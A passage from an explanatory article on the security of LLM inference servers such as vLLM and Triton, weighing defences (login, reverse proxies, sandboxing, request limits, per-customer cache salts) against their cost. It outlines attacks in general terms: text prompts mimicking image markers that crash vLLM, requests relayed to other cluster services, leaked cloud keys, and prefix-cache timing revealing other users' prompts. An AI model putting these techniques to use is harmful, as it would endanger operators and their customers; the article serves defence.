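The third is an ordinary request, which the network must let through for the server to be useful. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44222* describes text prompts that could crash vLLM before version 0.20.0. The prompts imitated vLLM's image markers, so the server looked for an image that wasn't there. Valid requests alone could also trigger the cache faults that Zhao and colleagues found.

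A request can also make the server attack the network that is meant to protect it. Akaoma's *vllm CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists a flaw, fixed in version 0.14.1, that let an attacker send requests from a vLLM server to other services in its cluster. For example, the attacker could send a management service false reports about the cache and make the whole system unstable. Services that accept any request from within the cluster have no defence against this.

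vLLM's use of Ray shows how much can depend on that trust. When vLLM runs on a Ray cluster, one version of its launcher copies nearly all the main process's environment to every other machine, which can include cloud keys and Hugging Face tokens. The guide justifies this by treating the whole cluster as equally trusted. An administrator who wants to keep a key on one machine has to list it as an exception.

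A private network is still probably the best first step for Ray clusters, trackers and internal ports because it blocks the largest group of attackers at once, but it doesn't justify leaving out a login.

### What the defences cost

Some of these defences take little time or effort. Checking a resolved path takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to write the file, and mainly inconveniences administrators who deliberately link to folders elsewhere. Starting Triton under its restricted account takes one extra option, though the administrator may have to change the permissions on some folders. Backups need storage and an occasional test that they can be restored.

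Requiring a login takes more work than it seems to, because developers often protect only part of a server. An earlier version of vLLM's guide listed one group of web addresses that the API key protected. The current guide lists four, but without a key a stranger can still send prompts to the model through other addresses, or pause the server. The guide therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server that passes on only the requests an administrator has listed. NVIDIA also leaves access control for Triton mainly to such a server, and OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* gives the same advice for Intel's inference server. A company that adds a proxy has another program to run and update, and a new feature may not work until someone adds it to the list.

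In its guide, NVIDIA tells developers to treat values as untrusted even when they come from logged-in users, and to check them before opening a file, starting a program or fetching an address. It also recommends keeping changes to the set of models disabled while Triton is running, as they are by default, because anyone who can add a model may be able to run code. Teams that frequently change their models must either restart the server each time or enable the feature and guard it closely.

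Speed is the usual argument for leaving out protection between machines. According to vLLM's guide, PyTorch's communication system has no authorization "for performance reasons" and sends its messages unencrypted. The guide gives no figure for the time saved. Machines sharing a model exchange data constantly, so encrypting all of it could slow them down considerably, but checking a key once when a machine joins the group should take almost no time.

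Sandboxing has a clearer overhead, because data has to pass from one process to another. Triton uses shared memory to avoid that overhead, and the shared memory gave attackers a way in. The overhead is easier to accept for a video decoder, since the server decodes each video only once. A sandbox also has to block the right kinds of access. vLLM's optional tool for running model-written code uses a container, but by default the container may still be able to reach the internal network and the address that provides cloud credentials.

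Limits on requests inconvenience legitimate users. By default, vLLM rejects audio longer than ten minutes. An administrator can also restrict image links to a list of approved websites, which would have blocked an attack like the one on LMDeploy but also blocks customers' pictures from other sites. Some default limits are high, such as the 16,384 separate answers allowed per request, for which the guide's suggested limit is 64 or 128 on a public server.

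Separating customers from one another requires the most extra computation of any defence. vLLM reuses earlier work when two prompts begin the same way, so a quick reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same opening words. An administrator can prevent this by giving each customer a secret value, called a salt, so that only requests with the same salt share stored work. The server then has to repeat that work when different customers' prompts begin the same way.

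Salts don't fully isolate customers from one another. For full isolation, the guide recommends running a separate copy of vLLM for each customer. If each copy needs two GPUs, ten customers need 20. A hospital may find that worth paying for, but a company offering a cheap chatbot probably won't.
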